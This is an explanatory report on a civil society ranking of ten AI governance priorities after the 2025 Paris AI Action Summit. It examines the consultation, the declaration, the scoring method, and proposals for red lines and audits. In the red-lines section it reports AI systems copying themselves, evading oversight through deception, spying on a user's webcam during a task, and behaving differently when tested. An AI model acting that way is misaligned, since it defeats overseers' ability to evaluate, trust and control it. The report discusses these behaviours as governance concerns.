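# The Ten AI Governance Priorities: a Civil Society Ranking from the 2025 Paris AI Action Summit

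## What was asked of the Paris summit and what it delivered

The ten AI governance priorities are a ranked list of measures, from legally binding bans on certain AI systems at the top to regular international summits at the bottom. The Future Society and Renaissance Numérique drew up the list and asked civil society organisations to rank the measures, and 44 did. They voted between 15 and 25 February 2025, after the Paris AI Action Summit of 10–11 February, so the ranking could not have influenced the summit.

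Jeanmaire, Galissaire and colleagues published *10 AI Governance Priorities* on 2 April 2025. The Future Society is a non-profit that works on AI governance, and Renaissance Numérique is a French think tank on digital policy. The paper uses "civil society organisation" broadly, to include think tanks and academic institutions as well as advocacy groups. Its list came from an official consultation before the summit and a workshop held during it. Much of the list repeats requests from the consultation that governments at the summit did not take up.

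The Paris summit, which France and India co-chaired, was the third in a series that the British government started at Bletchley Park in November 2023. There, 29 governments and a handful of companies discussed the dangers of the most capable ("frontier") AI models. Those dangers ranged from easier cyberattacks and bioweapons to people losing control of autonomous systems, according to *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI. The second summit, held in Seoul in May 2024, covered innovation and inclusivity as well as safety. Paris drew more than 1,000 people from over 100 countries, and the French hosts widened the agenda much further. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit review*, the organisers divided the programme into five strands, and only those on trust and global governance were close to the concerns of Bletchley. The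 other three covered AI in public services, jobs, and innovation and culture.

### The consultation before the summit

In September 2024 the online consultation platform Make.org opened a public consultation with Sciences Po, the AI & Society Institute, the French National Digital Council and The Future Society, in partnership with the French Presidency. According to its announcement, *Launch of an Open Consultation to Engage Citizens, Academics, and Civil Society*, anyone could submit ideas and vote on other people's in an online debate. Academics, research institutes and civil society organisations could also send written contributions on the summit's themes. The organisers intended to give the summit's planners a summary in December.

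Make.org ran the citizens' part around a single question, which is also the title of its report, *What are your ideas for shaping AI to serve the public good?* (2024). Between 16 September and 4 November, 11,661 participants submitted 575 proposals, of which Make.org validated 502, and cast 121,325 votes. (The consultation's results page, also titled *What are your ideas for shaping AI to serve the public good?*, has the same totals for participants and votes but gives 649 proposals and a start two days later.)

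Participants could vote for a proposal, vote against it or stay neutral. A proposal with more than 60% of votes in favour went into a "consensus zone". One with less than 60% in favour and more than 15% against went into a "controversy zone". Make.org set aside proposals that more than 60% of voters rejected, or on which more than 40% were neutral. It then removed borderline cases, keeping consensus proposals only if they had more than 63% in favour, and controversial ones only if they had less than 55% in favour and more than 20% against. Finally, its analysts grouped similar proposals into 15 popular ideas and 9 controversial ones.

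"Monitor the expansion of AI and better define its role in society" is a typical popular idea. It combines 34 proposals, many of them about keeping AI under human control, and drew 86% agreement. "Stop the use of AI" is on the controversial list, and one proposal to that effect got 49% in favour and 39% against. The largest controversial idea combines 56 proposals to use AI to simplify administrative procedures, and voters split 43% to 43% on one of them.

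These numbers are limited evidence of public opinion. The participants chose themselves, and they were older than the general population. People aged 55 and over cast 53% of the votes but make up 42% of the population in Make.org's comparison. That comparison uses figures from INSEE, the French statistics office, so the participants were probably mostly French, although Jeanmaire and colleagues call the exercise global. The popular ideas are also very general. Besides the one on monitoring AI, three others on governance scored between 81% and 85%: harmonising global ethics and governance, using AI to safeguard democracies, and strengthening legal frameworks. These are easy to agree with, so 81% for "legal frameworks" is weak evidence of support for a particular law. Some of the citizens' proposals behind these ideas are more specific. They include restrictions on AI in education, recruitment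 and the arms sector, and regular reports on AI like those of the IPCC, the UN's climate science panel.

The experts were more concrete. The Future Society led their part of the consultation and gathered contributions from over 200 people and organisations in academia, non-profits, unions and scientific bodies across five continents. The result was 15 proposed deliverables for the summit under five headings:

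- **Global governance:** international scientific cooperation on AI risks, and a real role for civil society and the Global South.
- **Shared standards for safe AI:** clear thresholds for oversight, and a public report card on company commitments.
- **Education and work:** a global initiative on AI education and critical thinking, and an international task force on disruption in the labour market.
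- **Environment:** a "GreenAI Leaderboard" and mandatory efficiency standards.
- **Public interest:** AI for healthcare, climate action and the fight against disinformation.

A risk threshold is a level of danger or capability, fixed in advance, at which a developer must add safeguards or stop. The report card addressed a complaint in OpenMined's *Towards an inclusive AI governance process ahead of the AI Action Summit* that nobody had a way to check whether AI companies kept the promises they made at the earlier summits. OpenMined, which works on ways to evaluate AI systems without exposing private data, also contributed to proposals for international auditing standards and for joint testing by the government AI safety institutes.

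An online summary says the consultation found 68% citizen support for risk thresholds and 77% for corporate accountability. The results page shows neither figure, and none of the citizens' 24 ideas is about thresholds or company promises, so it is safer not to rely on these figures.

### What governments signed in Paris

The AI Action Summit's declaration, the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), lists six priorities: wider access to AI; AI that is open, ethical, safe and trustworthy; innovation without market concentration; good effects on jobs; sustainability; and international coordination. It also covers three concrete projects. Nine founding governments launched a platform for public-interest AI, and the signatories welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use and called for a network of observatories on AI's effects on work.

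The rest of the statement commits its signatories to little. They "recognize the need" for inclusive dialogue and "take notes" of discussions elsewhere. They reaffirm a commitment that the UN General Assembly had already adopted in its Global Digital Compact, to start a global dialogue and an independent scientific panel on AI. On risk, they commit only to "keep addressing the risks of AI to information integrity" and to continue work on transparency.

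The text contains no risk thresholds, no prohibited uses of AI, no duties for companies and no procedure for checking on earlier promises. It only notes the voluntary commitments from Bletchley and Seoul. The word "audit" appears once, in a list of fields where the new platform may support projects. A note at the top limits the text to civil uses of AI. The text is also not binding, and the Council of the European Union's *End of written procedure* (2025) records the EU's approval under the label "NBI", for non-binding instrument.

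That record also shows that EU delegations finished voting on the evening of 6 February, four days before the summit opened. By then, *Leaked*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, had published a draft dated 30 January that matches the final text almost word for word. The conversations at the Grand Palais, including the civil society workshop, therefore came too late to affect the declaration. Of the civil society exercises described here, only the consultation of late 2024 was early enough that it could have influenced the text.

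The omission of thresholds was conspicuous because governments had said they would work on them. In the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), ministers from 27 states and a representative of the EU planned to identify the point at which the risk from a frontier model "would be severe absent appropriate mitigations". This included risks from capabilities such as helping non-state actors to obtain chemical or biological weapons, and evading human oversight through deception or through copying itself without permission. They aimed to have proposals ready to consider before the summit in France.

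Twenty-one of those 27 states, including the two hosts, France and India, signed the Paris statement less than nine months later. In Seoul, ministers had spoken only of a plan and an ambition, and no state undertook to adopt a threshold. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* presented this more firmly at the time, as countries agreeing for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds. Even on the weaker reading, governments should have had proposals to discuss by February 2025, but the Paris statement contains neither a proposal nor a new deadline for one.

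At Seoul, several companies had also committed to publish safety frameworks in time for Paris. According to RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, the French programme did not include any follow-up with them. The experts' report card should have filled this gap.

### Who signed, and why two governments refused

The copy of the summit statement on the Canadian government's site, AI Action Summit (2025), lists 58 countries as signatories, plus the European Union and the African Union Commission. China signed, though it had not signed the ministers' statement in Seoul. Brazil, Japan, Nigeria, South Africa and most of Europe also signed. Other signatories include the UN, the OECD, the AI company Hugging Face and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group.

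The United States and the United Kingdom did not sign. Wildeford points out in *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit* that Israel, Saudi Arabia, Turkey and the Philippines, which had signed at Bletchley, did not sign in Paris either. But the US and UK are home to many of the leading AI developers, and the UK had started the summit series.

Explaining Britain's refusal to sign, a government spokesperson told the BBC that ministers agreed with much of the declaration but found too little "practical clarity on global governance" in it and too little on the harder questions of national security. Britain had signed separate summit agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity. In the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, found it "difficult to pinpoint" what the government disagreed with. The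 prime minister's office added that the text did not reflect its position on "opportunity and security" and denied following Washington, according to LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over 'opportunity and security' concerns* (2025). When a member of the House of Lords asked again that July, the minister Twycross (2025) gave the same two reasons in nearly the same words.

The US government gave no reasons for not signing, the Law Gazette reported. People usually cite Vice President JD Vance's speech to the summit, in which he warned against an "overly precautionary regulatory regime". DW quotes him as also arguing that partnering with cheap technology from authoritarian states means "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master". Neither point fits very well as an objection to this text, which regulates nothing. China's signature or the text's vocabulary may have mattered. A week before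 the summit, the newsletter Transformer doubted that the Trump administration would sign a document about diversity, inclusivity and sustainability. Herbie Bradley, formerly of the UK AI Safety Institute, told Transformer that if the Americans stayed out, the UK "should strongly consider also declining to sign".

If their stated reasons were sincere, the UK and the US refused to sign the declaration over nearly opposite concerns. The UK wanted more in it about security and governance, while the US was wary of governance itself. Adding risk thresholds might have persuaded the UK to sign, but it's hard to see how they would have persuaded the US.

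### The 55% assessment

The Future Society published its assessment of the summit on 28 February 2025, three days after the ranking vote closed, and concluded that the summit had implemented 55% of the consultation's recommendations.

A simple count of the 15 deliverables cannot produce 55%, since eight would be 53% and nine would be 60%. The Future Society must have given partial credit, such as 8.25 points out of 15, or counted from a different base, such as 11 recommendations out of 20. The scoring method matters because many outcomes fell just short of what the experts asked for, and a strict marker could score the same outcomes well below 55%. The experts asked for an international task force on labour market disruption, and governments announced observatories, which could count as a half, a quarter or nothing. They also asked for a role for civil society in governance, and got a sentence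 recognising the need for dialogue.

The successes and gaps are easier to agree on than the percentage. Jeanmaire and colleagues, three of whom work at The Future Society, credit the summit with Current AI (the foundation for public-interest AI), the observatories on work and a leaderboard for the energy efficiency of AI models. They add that without enforceable mechanisms the major risks will probably go unchecked. The statement supports that division. Governments delivered where they could fund something or set up a body to study it, but the statement includes no deliverables that would have constrained companies, such as the thresholds, the report card and the mandatory efficiency standards.

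The Future Society co-organised the consultation and led its expert half, so it was also grading the response to its own work. It had some reason to show that the exercise had been worthwhile and some reason to show that much remained to be done, and a score just above half is consistent with both. This doesn't make the assessment wrong, but 55% is best read as an interested party's estimate.

### A missed opportunity or a useful turn

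Defenders of the summit emphasize its breadth. In his editorial for the French Presidency's *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit*, President Emmanuel Macron presents AI as a great opportunity for health, education, work and innovation. Anne Bouverot, his envoy for the summit, had dismissed catastrophic risks as "science fiction". The Atlantic Council's *At the Paris AI Action Summit, the Global South rises* describes the meeting as reflecting a growing consensus that AI must be both innovative and rooted in shared prosperity. The Partnership on AI's *The AI Action Summit* presents the next meeting, in India, as a chance to set a common agenda, though the Partnership had itself signed the statement and was hardly neutral.

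Some less likely sources also praised the summit. In *AI Action Summit in Paris*, Müller and Spielkamp ask whether it was a missed opportunity, but they credit it with permanently bringing the sustainability of AI into international politics. Attendees who spoke to Computer Weekly broadly agreed that Paris had opened more room for competing visions of AI, but they worried about the push for deregulation. Nicolas Moës, director of The Future Society, told Transformer that the energy observatory was an "important step forward" and matched what the consultation had recommended.

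The citizens' consultation is this side's best evidence. Its popular ideas include limiting AI's environmental impact, managing its effects on employment and using it for medical diagnosis, all closer to the Paris agenda than to Bletchley's. A summit about frontier risks alone would have left out most of what the 11,661 participants raised. But they also backed stronger legal frameworks and human control over AI, and the summit delivered little on those.

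Critics from the AI safety field objected mainly to the missing thresholds and the silence on catastrophic risk. Andrea Miotti of the campaign group ControlAI called the leaked draft "wholly devoid of any action to address AI risk". The computer scientist Stuart Russell, quoted in Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit*, called the omission "negligence of an unprecedented magnitude". *'Devoid of any meaning'* (Davies, 2025) collected similar reactions from experts in Paris. People did discuss loss of control, but at side events. *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, described industry and investors looking for business while everyone else seemed to be at "an entirely separate, although very lively, summit".

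Rights groups had a different complaint, about whose interests the summit served and which law it followed. One participant in New America's *An Inside Look into the Paris AI Summit* regretted that governments had not addressed the global inequalities to which AI contributes. Komaitis (2025), in *At the AI Action Summit, bragging rights for hosts*, wanted the organisers to rethink how stakeholders take part, so that meetings end in concrete results that stakeholders support. The digital rights organisation Access Now was harsher. Its *AI Action Summit* describes civil society's role as still "ad-hoc and limited" and the summit's outcome as below a standard that the UN General Assembly had already set. Several General Assembly resolutions call for prohibiting AI systems that are impossible to operate in compliance with human rights law.

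The safety groups wanted limits on dangerous capabilities, and Access Now wanted limits on systems that violate rights. Both demands amount to prohibiting some AI systems regardless of their benefits. The Paris statement contains no such rule. Two weeks later, the 44 organisations ranked one as their top priority.

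## How the ten priorities were chosen and ranked

The ten measures grew out of a three-hour workshop on 11 February 2025, the summit's second day, at the offices of the law firm Racine in central Paris. Seven organisations hosted it as an official side event: The Future Society, Renaissance Numérique, the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, Digihumanism, Connected by Data, Wikimedia France and the Avaaz Foundation. (Tim Davies (2025), in *Global AI Governance*, listed only six hosts, without Digihumanism.)

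According to the programme in Renaissance Numérique's *Global AI Governance* (2025), Caroline Jeanmaire of The Future Society opened with the results of the pre-summit consultation. Sarah Andrew of Avaaz then spoke on AI's damage to human rights, and Henry Papadatos of SaferAI on evaluating how large AI companies manage risk. Zakariyau Yusuf of the Tech Governance Project covered coordination among African organisations, and Jessica Galissaire of Renaissance Numérique covered including civil society in global governance. That left just over an hour for open discussion, when people in the room and online could also submit ideas through a polling platform.

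The final list covers more than the hosts had planned to discuss. They wanted a "wish list" for civil society's engagement in global AI governance, and all six questions on the programme were about participation, including what had worked, what stood in the way, and whether the lead-up to the Paris summit had been inclusive. Only two of the ten final measures are about who takes part and where they meet, and they ranked fifth and tenth. Most of the others are about controlling AI systems or preparing for the harm they might do.

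Jeanmaire and colleagues don't explain the shift. They describe the participants' task as finding gaps in governance and proposing ways to fill them, so the hosts may have asked a broader question on the day. The participants had also just seen a presentation of the consultation's results, so any overlap between their proposals and those results is weak evidence that the two groups reached the same view independently.

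### From 61 participants to ten options

Sixty-one participants submitted proposals, which the organisers condensed into 15 measures. (These are not the 15 deliverables the experts proposed before the summit.) Renaissance Numérique and The Future Society then merged the 15 into ten "for easier voting". Their paper doesn't list the original 15 or explain which ones they combined.

Some of the ten options still contain several demands. The second combines mandatory audits of general-purpose AI (models that can do many kinds of task) by bodies independent of the developer, checks on whether companies keep their safety commitments, and penalties if they don't. An organisation that wanted the audits but not the penalties had no way to express that. The ninth option combines sustainability, equity and labour protections, though a trade union and an environmental group might each care about only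 one of them. It ranked ninth even though bundling should help an option by attracting supporters of every part. The red lines option is ambiguous in a different way. It would prohibit "certain" AI systems, so two organisations could both rank it first and disagree about what to ban.

The organisers circulated the ranking survey from 15 to 25 February through civil society networks and professional channels. Respondents were anonymous and described themselves as civil society representatives, in the paper's broad sense of the term.

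Renaissance Numérique's title for the paper refers to 40 organisations, but its text gives 44, as does the title in The Future Society's listing. The published scores fit 44 better. With 40 respondents, averages would move in steps of 0.025, so three of the scores (4.36, 4.21 and 3.16) would be impossible. With 44, nine of the ten scores correspond to a whole-number point total, and the tenth is off by 0.01.

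| Rank | Measure | Score | Authors' group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Legally binding red lines against certain high-risk or uncontrollable AI systems | 7.25 | Enforcement |
| 2 | Mandatory independent audits of general-purpose AI, with verification of safety commitments and penalties | 6.52 | Enforcement |
| 3 | Crisis management frameworks and rapid-response protocols | 5.98 | Risk management |
| 4 | Strong legal protection for whistleblowers | 5.27 | Risk management |
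| 5 | A strong role for civil society, including organisations from the Global South | 4.73 | Inclusive governance |
| 6 | Support for the global network of AI safety and security institutes | 4.36 | Risk management |
| 7 | Regular independent scientific reports on AI's risks and effects | 4.21 | Risk management |
| 8 | Large "AI for Good" collaborations in fields such as health, climate and education | 3.77 | Beneficial applications |
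| 9 | Sustainability, equity and labour protections within AI governance | 3.57 | Beneficial applications |
| 10 | Regular high-level summits on the model of environmental conferences | 3.16 | Inclusive governance |

The four groups come from the paper's own analysis, and nobody voted on them. Their average scores are about 6.9 for enforcement, 5.0 for risk management, 3.9 for inclusive governance and 3.7 for beneficial applications. Jeanmaire and colleagues present the groups as parts of one system, in which research identifies risks, audits check compliance, whistleblowers expose what formal checks miss and crisis protocols allow a fast response.

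The boundaries between the groups are debatable. A whistleblower law binds employers just as an audit requirement binds developers, so it could also belong in the enforcement group, whose average would then fall to 6.3. In its grouping, *The Ten AI Governance Priorities* describes the tenth measure as summits "with multi-stakeholder involvement", words that were not in the option respondents ranked.

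### The scoring

The survey used a form of the Borda count, a ranked voting method. A first place earned a measure 10 points, a second place 9, and so on down to 1 for tenth place. Each measure's score is its average number of points across all respondents.

A respondent who ranked all ten measures assigned 10 + 9 + … + 1 = 55 points. If every respondent had done so, the ten average scores would add up to 55. They add up to 48.82, so some respondents left measures unranked. The average ballot is 6.18 points short, roughly the same as leaving the last three places empty (3 + 2 + 1 = 6).

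The organisers ran the poll on Slido, an online polling tool. Slido's *Create and run a ranking poll* (2021) explains that the tool divides an option's points by the number of participants, and gives zero points to an option that a participant did not rank. This fits the poll's stated scale, on which a score of 0 means that no organisation ranked the item. If every ballot were complete, the lowest possible score would be 1.

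The 44 ballots are missing about 272 points in total, which several patterns could explain. Nearly everyone might have left about three measures unranked. Or 18 respondents might have ranked only their top five while the other 26 ranked everything. At the extreme, six respondents might have ranked just one measure each, which would account for 270 of the missing points.

This matters most at the bottom of the table, where a low score can reflect low placement, omission or both. Regular summits got 3.16, or 139 points in total. That score could result from all 44 organisations placing summits seventh or eighth, or from 20 placing them around fourth and the other 24 leaving them out. Readers therefore can't tell from the score whether nobody was keen on summits or almost half the respondents were fairly keen.

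*The original Borda count and partial voting* (Emerson, 2013) describes an incentive problem that partial ballots also create. If a first choice earns full points however few options a voter ranks, voters do best by ranking only one. A respondent who ranked red lines first and audits second on a full ballot would give them 10 and 9 points, but ranking only red lines would give them 10 and 0. Under Borda's original rule, the last preference cast earned 1 point, so a voter's only choice would have received 1 point. There is no sign that anyone voted tactically here, and little was at stake. Still, respondents who stopped early gave their favourites a bigger lead over the rest than respondents who ranked the whole list.

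### How much consensus there was

The paper calls the averages "consensus scores" and reports "overwhelming consensus" on legally binding measures, but an average can't establish how much the respondents agree. Suppose four organisations rank three measures, with 3 points for first place, 2 for second and 1 for third. Two of them rank audits first, summits second and red lines third. The other two rank red lines first, summits second and audits third. Every measure averages 2, even though the four agree completely on where to put summits and are evenly divided on the other two.

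The same problem affects the winning score of 7.25, which is 319 points. Red lines could have reached it with 31 first places, one second place and 12 omissions, or with no first places, 11 third places and 33 fourth places. The actual rankings were probably somewhere in between, but the average alone doesn't show where. If every respondent ranked red lines, the average position was between third and fourth.

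Taken together, though, the ten averages do say something about overall agreement. Had all 44 respondents submitted the same ranking, the scores would have run 10, 9, 8 and so on down to 1. Had their preferences cancelled out, all ten scores would have been equal. Kendall's W, which *Strategic equity compensation*, a study of share-based pay, uses to check agreement among experts, puts this on a scale from 0 to 1:

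W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n))

Here m is the number of voters, n is the number of options, and S is the sum of the squared deviations of the options' totals from their mean. With averages instead of totals, the m² drops out. The squared deviations of the ten published averages from their mean of 4.88 add up to 16.3, so W is 12 × 16.3 / 990, or about 0.20. Treating the unranked measures as tied for the remaining places would change W, but probably not by much.

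Random ballots from 44 respondents would give a W of about 0.02 on average, so the organisations clearly shared some preferences, but their agreement was weak. *Italian consensus on pediatric myopia* required a W of at least 0.70 to count a ranking as a consensus. That standard is harsh here, because the Italian experts answered over three rounds and had a chance to converge, while the civil society organisations voted once. Even so, a W of 0.20 is far too low to call the agreement "overwhelming".

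The organisations may have overwhelmingly supported red lines, but the survey wasn't designed to detect this. A ranking forces respondents to put something last even if they strongly favour all ten measures. Researchers who want to measure consensus usually ask about agreement directly. *How Delphi studies in the health sciences find consensus* covers 287 Delphi studies, in which experts answer questions over several rounds. In 81% of them, the researchers defined consensus as a percentage of experts agreeing, generally with a cut-off of 70%, 75% or 80%. Direct questioning has also been used in AI governance. For *Towards best practices in AGI safety* (2023), 51 of 92 invited experts rated how far they agreed with each of 50 statements about what leading AI developers should do. That design shows how much support each measure has but is worse at showing which ones people would pick first,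 and Jeanmaire and colleagues wanted to identify priorities.

The top and bottom of the list are well separated, but neighbouring places often are not. Safety institutes, in sixth place, lead scientific reports, in seventh, by only 7 points. If a single respondent had swapped them between third and seventh place, their order would have reversed. Red lines lead audits by 32 points, an average of 0.73 points per respondent. If the 44 respondents were a random sample of some larger group, the standard error on a gap like that would be about 0.6, so first place would not be certain.

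### Who the respondents were

The 44 were not a random sample, and the organisers published no breakdown of them by region or type of organisation, so outsiders can't tell how many came from the Global South. This matters because the fifth priority on the list is a stronger role for organisations there. It is also unclear how many had attended the workshop and were ranking versions of their own proposals. Anonymity probably encouraged candour, but it makes it hard to confirm that each organisation voted only once. Slido lets organisers shuffle the options for each participant and hide the running results, but the paper doesn't mention whether they did either. Without shuffling, options near the top of the list may have had an advantage.

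Jeanmaire and colleagues call the sample modest, accept that it cannot represent all of civil society, and want readers to treat the ranking as "a starting point for further dialogue and research". They also warn against reading the lower-ranked measures as unimportant, since all ten had already passed the earlier stages. They argue that a structured method and varied participants give a useful snapshot of where civil society is heading. The method is structured, and a Borda count is a sensible way to find options that many people can accept, but it is hard to be confident that the participants were varied without a breakdown of who they were. The paper's conclusion also calls the priorities "a clear mandate for AI governance", which is a much stronger claim than a snapshot can support.

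A survey by Globethics, an ethics organisation based in Geneva, gives a fuller account of its respondents. *Pathways to Inclusion* (Gálvez Callirgos, 2025) reports on 85 organisations from Africa, Latin America and the Caribbean, and South and Southeast Asia that answered in June 2025. Most were African, and nearly half had more than 50 staff. The survey has a similar recruitment problem because Globethics distributed it through its own networks, but Gálvez Callirgos discloses this and adds that working mainly in English may have kept some organisations out.

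The survey questions covered civil society's own position, so the results can't confirm or contradict the ranking. When asked what would most strengthen their role in AI governance, 59% of respondents chose technical training, 54% funding and 41% better coordination with each other. None of these is among the ten measures, though all three would help with the fifth, participation. Respondents gave current governance 2.76 out of 5 for how well it represents their regions. If more such organisations had taken part in the ranking survey, participation might well have ranked higher.

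The 44 were also unusual in having views on AI governance to rank. CIVICUS, the global civil society alliance, surveyed its members for *AI and Civil Society* (2026) and received 293 responses. Only 17% of respondents try to influence how companies and governments develop, deploy or regulate AI. Nearly half do no such advocacy, and about a third would like to. Lack of money and lack of expertise were among the main obstacles.

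Funding may also shape which demands reach a list like this one. Disha Verma of the Tech Global Institute told CIVICUS that in India there is plenty of money for work on safety institutes, red lines and guardrails, but none for people who argue that policing or welfare services don't need AI. This is one person's account of one country, but two of Verma's three examples of well-funded work appear among the ten measures. No measure proposes keeping AI out of a public service, though an organisation could read that into the red lines.

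## The four top-ranked priorities: red lines, audits, crisis plans and whistleblowers

### Red lines

The winning option was to set legally binding red lines, meaning bans that apply whatever the expected benefit, against "certain high-risk or uncontrollable AI systems". In a comment that Jeanmaire and colleagues printed with the results, Stuart Russell argued that such rules must cover both how people use AI and how AI systems behave. For example, a law could forbid governments from using AI to score citizens on their social behaviour, and it could also forbid AI systems from copying themselves to other computers without permission, which could possibly happen without any human intending it.

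Lawmakers would have to enforce bans on uses differently from bans on behaviours. In the World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* (2025), Russell and eight co-authors expect bans on uses to work mainly through penalties after the fact, like most rules on human conduct. Bans on behaviours may also need design requirements before release, because a system can do something forbidden while carrying out a legitimate request. Their example is an AI agent that spies on someone through a webcam to help with a task its user was entitled to set.

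The EU already had a binding list of banned uses when the 44 organisations voted. Article 5 of its AI Act began to apply on 2 February 2025, nine days before the workshop. It prohibits social scoring, harmful manipulation, untargeted scraping of facial images to build recognition databases, and predicting from profiling alone whether someone will commit a crime. Employers and schools may not use AI to infer people's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. Police may use live facial recognition in public only for a few purposes, such as finding a kidnapping victim. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

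The Act exempts military and national security uses, and Article 5 has no rule against systems that copy themselves or escape their operators' control. The Act therefore covers much of the "high-risk" part of the survey option but very little of the "uncontrollable" part.

For examples of banned behaviours, Jeanmaire and colleagues point to a statement from a March 2024 meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) in Beijing. The computer scientists there included the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposes that no AI system should:

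- copy or improve itself unless humans explicitly approve and help
- unduly increase its own power and influence
- substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction
- carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or similar harm
- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could or would cross the other four lines.

The Future Society, one of the survey's organisers, runs the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* with the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA). They launched the campaign at the UN General Assembly in September 2025. It asks governments to reach an international agreement on red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. More than 300 prominent people and 90 organisations have signed. The campaign gives examples of possible red lines but endorses none of them, leaving the definitions to scientists and diplomats. It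 also describes red lines as the measure with the widest support among research institutes and think tanks. If that claim rests on the ranking survey, 44 anonymous respondents are weak evidence for it.

In the six months after the launch, the organisers held six workshops in five countries. They report that the same six areas came up at every one: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and children's safety. But The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026), which covers a session with 76 experts in London in December 2025, also lists human rights and the autonomous control of critical infrastructure. Human rights are missing from the campaign's list, although the survey's top-ranked option was about systems "incompatible with human rights obligations".

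The end-of-2026 deadline will almost certainly pass without an agreement. On 24 September 2026, the two organisers and a third group published AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), still asking governments to open negotiations. They also asked governments to limit recursive self-improvement (RSI), meaning AI that improves itself, until developers can do it safely. Three days earlier, leaders of 20 countries and the European Commission had signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the Finnish president's office published. They want UN members to explore an institution that could convene states "when capability thresholds are crossed", but they name no thresholds. The leaders of the United States, China, Britain and France were not among the original signatories.

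The companies may now be less of an obstacle. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all called for strict limits on the same day, according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, a 2 December column by VandeHei and Allen (2026).

Sceptics doubt that anyone can define these lines precisely or check whether a system has crossed them. The IDAIS list depends on words such as "unduly" and "substantially". Russell and his co-authors concede that a ban on advising about weapons of mass destruction is hard to define, because what counts as effective advice depends on what the user already knows. Participants in London pointed out that AI already helps to improve AI, so any limit on self-improvement would look arbitrary. *AI red lines a research agenda*, which is sympathetic to the idea, warns that without measurable definitions it is easy to "move the goalposts" and let the next, more powerful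 model through.

Verification may be the harder problem. Some models behave differently when they detect a test, so passing one may prove little. The fifth IDAIS red line is meant to address this deception, but regulators would have to detect it with the same tests it can undermine.

Russell would put the burden of proof on developers, who would have to demonstrate "with high confidence" that their systems will never cross a line, but it isn't clear that any developer can do this. If no developer can offer such a guarantee for a current frontier model, regulators would have to either ban all such models or accept developers' assurances. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, are more optimistic, and argue that outsiders can verify and audit constraints on how companies develop and deploy these models. The Global Call cites the Chemical Weapons Convention,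 whose inspectors oversaw the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared stockpiles. Inspectors can weigh a stockpile, but they have no comparable way to measure what a model would do in an untested situation.

The objection is strongest against a long list of banned behaviours. It is much weaker against banned uses, which the EU has written into law, and against a few narrow behaviours that investigators can recognise, such as breaking into computers.

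### Audits

With mandatory audits, a developer would no longer be the only judge of whether its system is safe. David Evan Harris of the University of California, Berkeley, argues in the survey paper that companies have a basic conflict of interest when they check their own products against laws like the AI Act, and should not "grade their own homework". A developer that finds a serious fault late in testing has to weigh it against a launch date and a rival's next release, which an independent auditor does not have to do. Harris also wants auditors to be certified as competent and neutral.

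The Paris declaration mentions audits only in passing, and RUSI describes participants hastily organising presentations on company safety frameworks in hotels around the city.

Since then the EU has come closest to requiring outside evaluation. The AI Act obliges developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks. The code of practice that the European Commission published in July 2025 sets out one way to comply. Developers who sign it agree to bring in qualified independent evaluators, unless they can show that the model is as safe as one that has already gone through the process, or have searched for evaluators and found nobody suitable. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused. The Act's obligations apply whether or not a developer signs, and since August 2026 the Commission has had the power to fine developers who breach them.

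California relies on disclosure instead. SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, to publish a safety framework, follow it, and explain how far they used outside evaluators, though a developer could report that it used none. Legislators removed a requirement for yearly independent audits from 2030 that was in an earlier version of the bill. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is not much for companies of that size. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes a similar approach.

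The audit option on the ballot covered "bias, transparency, and accountability". Neither the code nor California's SB 53 provides such an audit, since the code's evaluations and the California law concentrate on catastrophic risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

The most recent international text on outside testing also comes from Paris. It is the declaration in the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), which resulted from a meeting on 9 November 2026. President Macron hosted about 50 leaders, executives and researchers, many of them by video.

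The published lists of signatories differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, and four civil society bodies. One of these bodies is SaferAI, whose Henry Papadatos had spoken at the February 2025 workshop. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published a day later, adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but omits the company Sakana AI. The declaration was open to new endorsements, which would explain the extra states but not the missing company. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the US Treasury Secretary joined the discussion, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

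The developers promise to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in a way "consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that already arranges some outside testing on its own terms could sign this and change nothing. The signatories also commit to "strict compliance", backed by independent evaluation, but only with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised. The Call has no deadlines, common risk limits or penalties, and CeSIA complained that it lacks enforcement power. It is still much closer to the survey's second priority than the summit declaration was.

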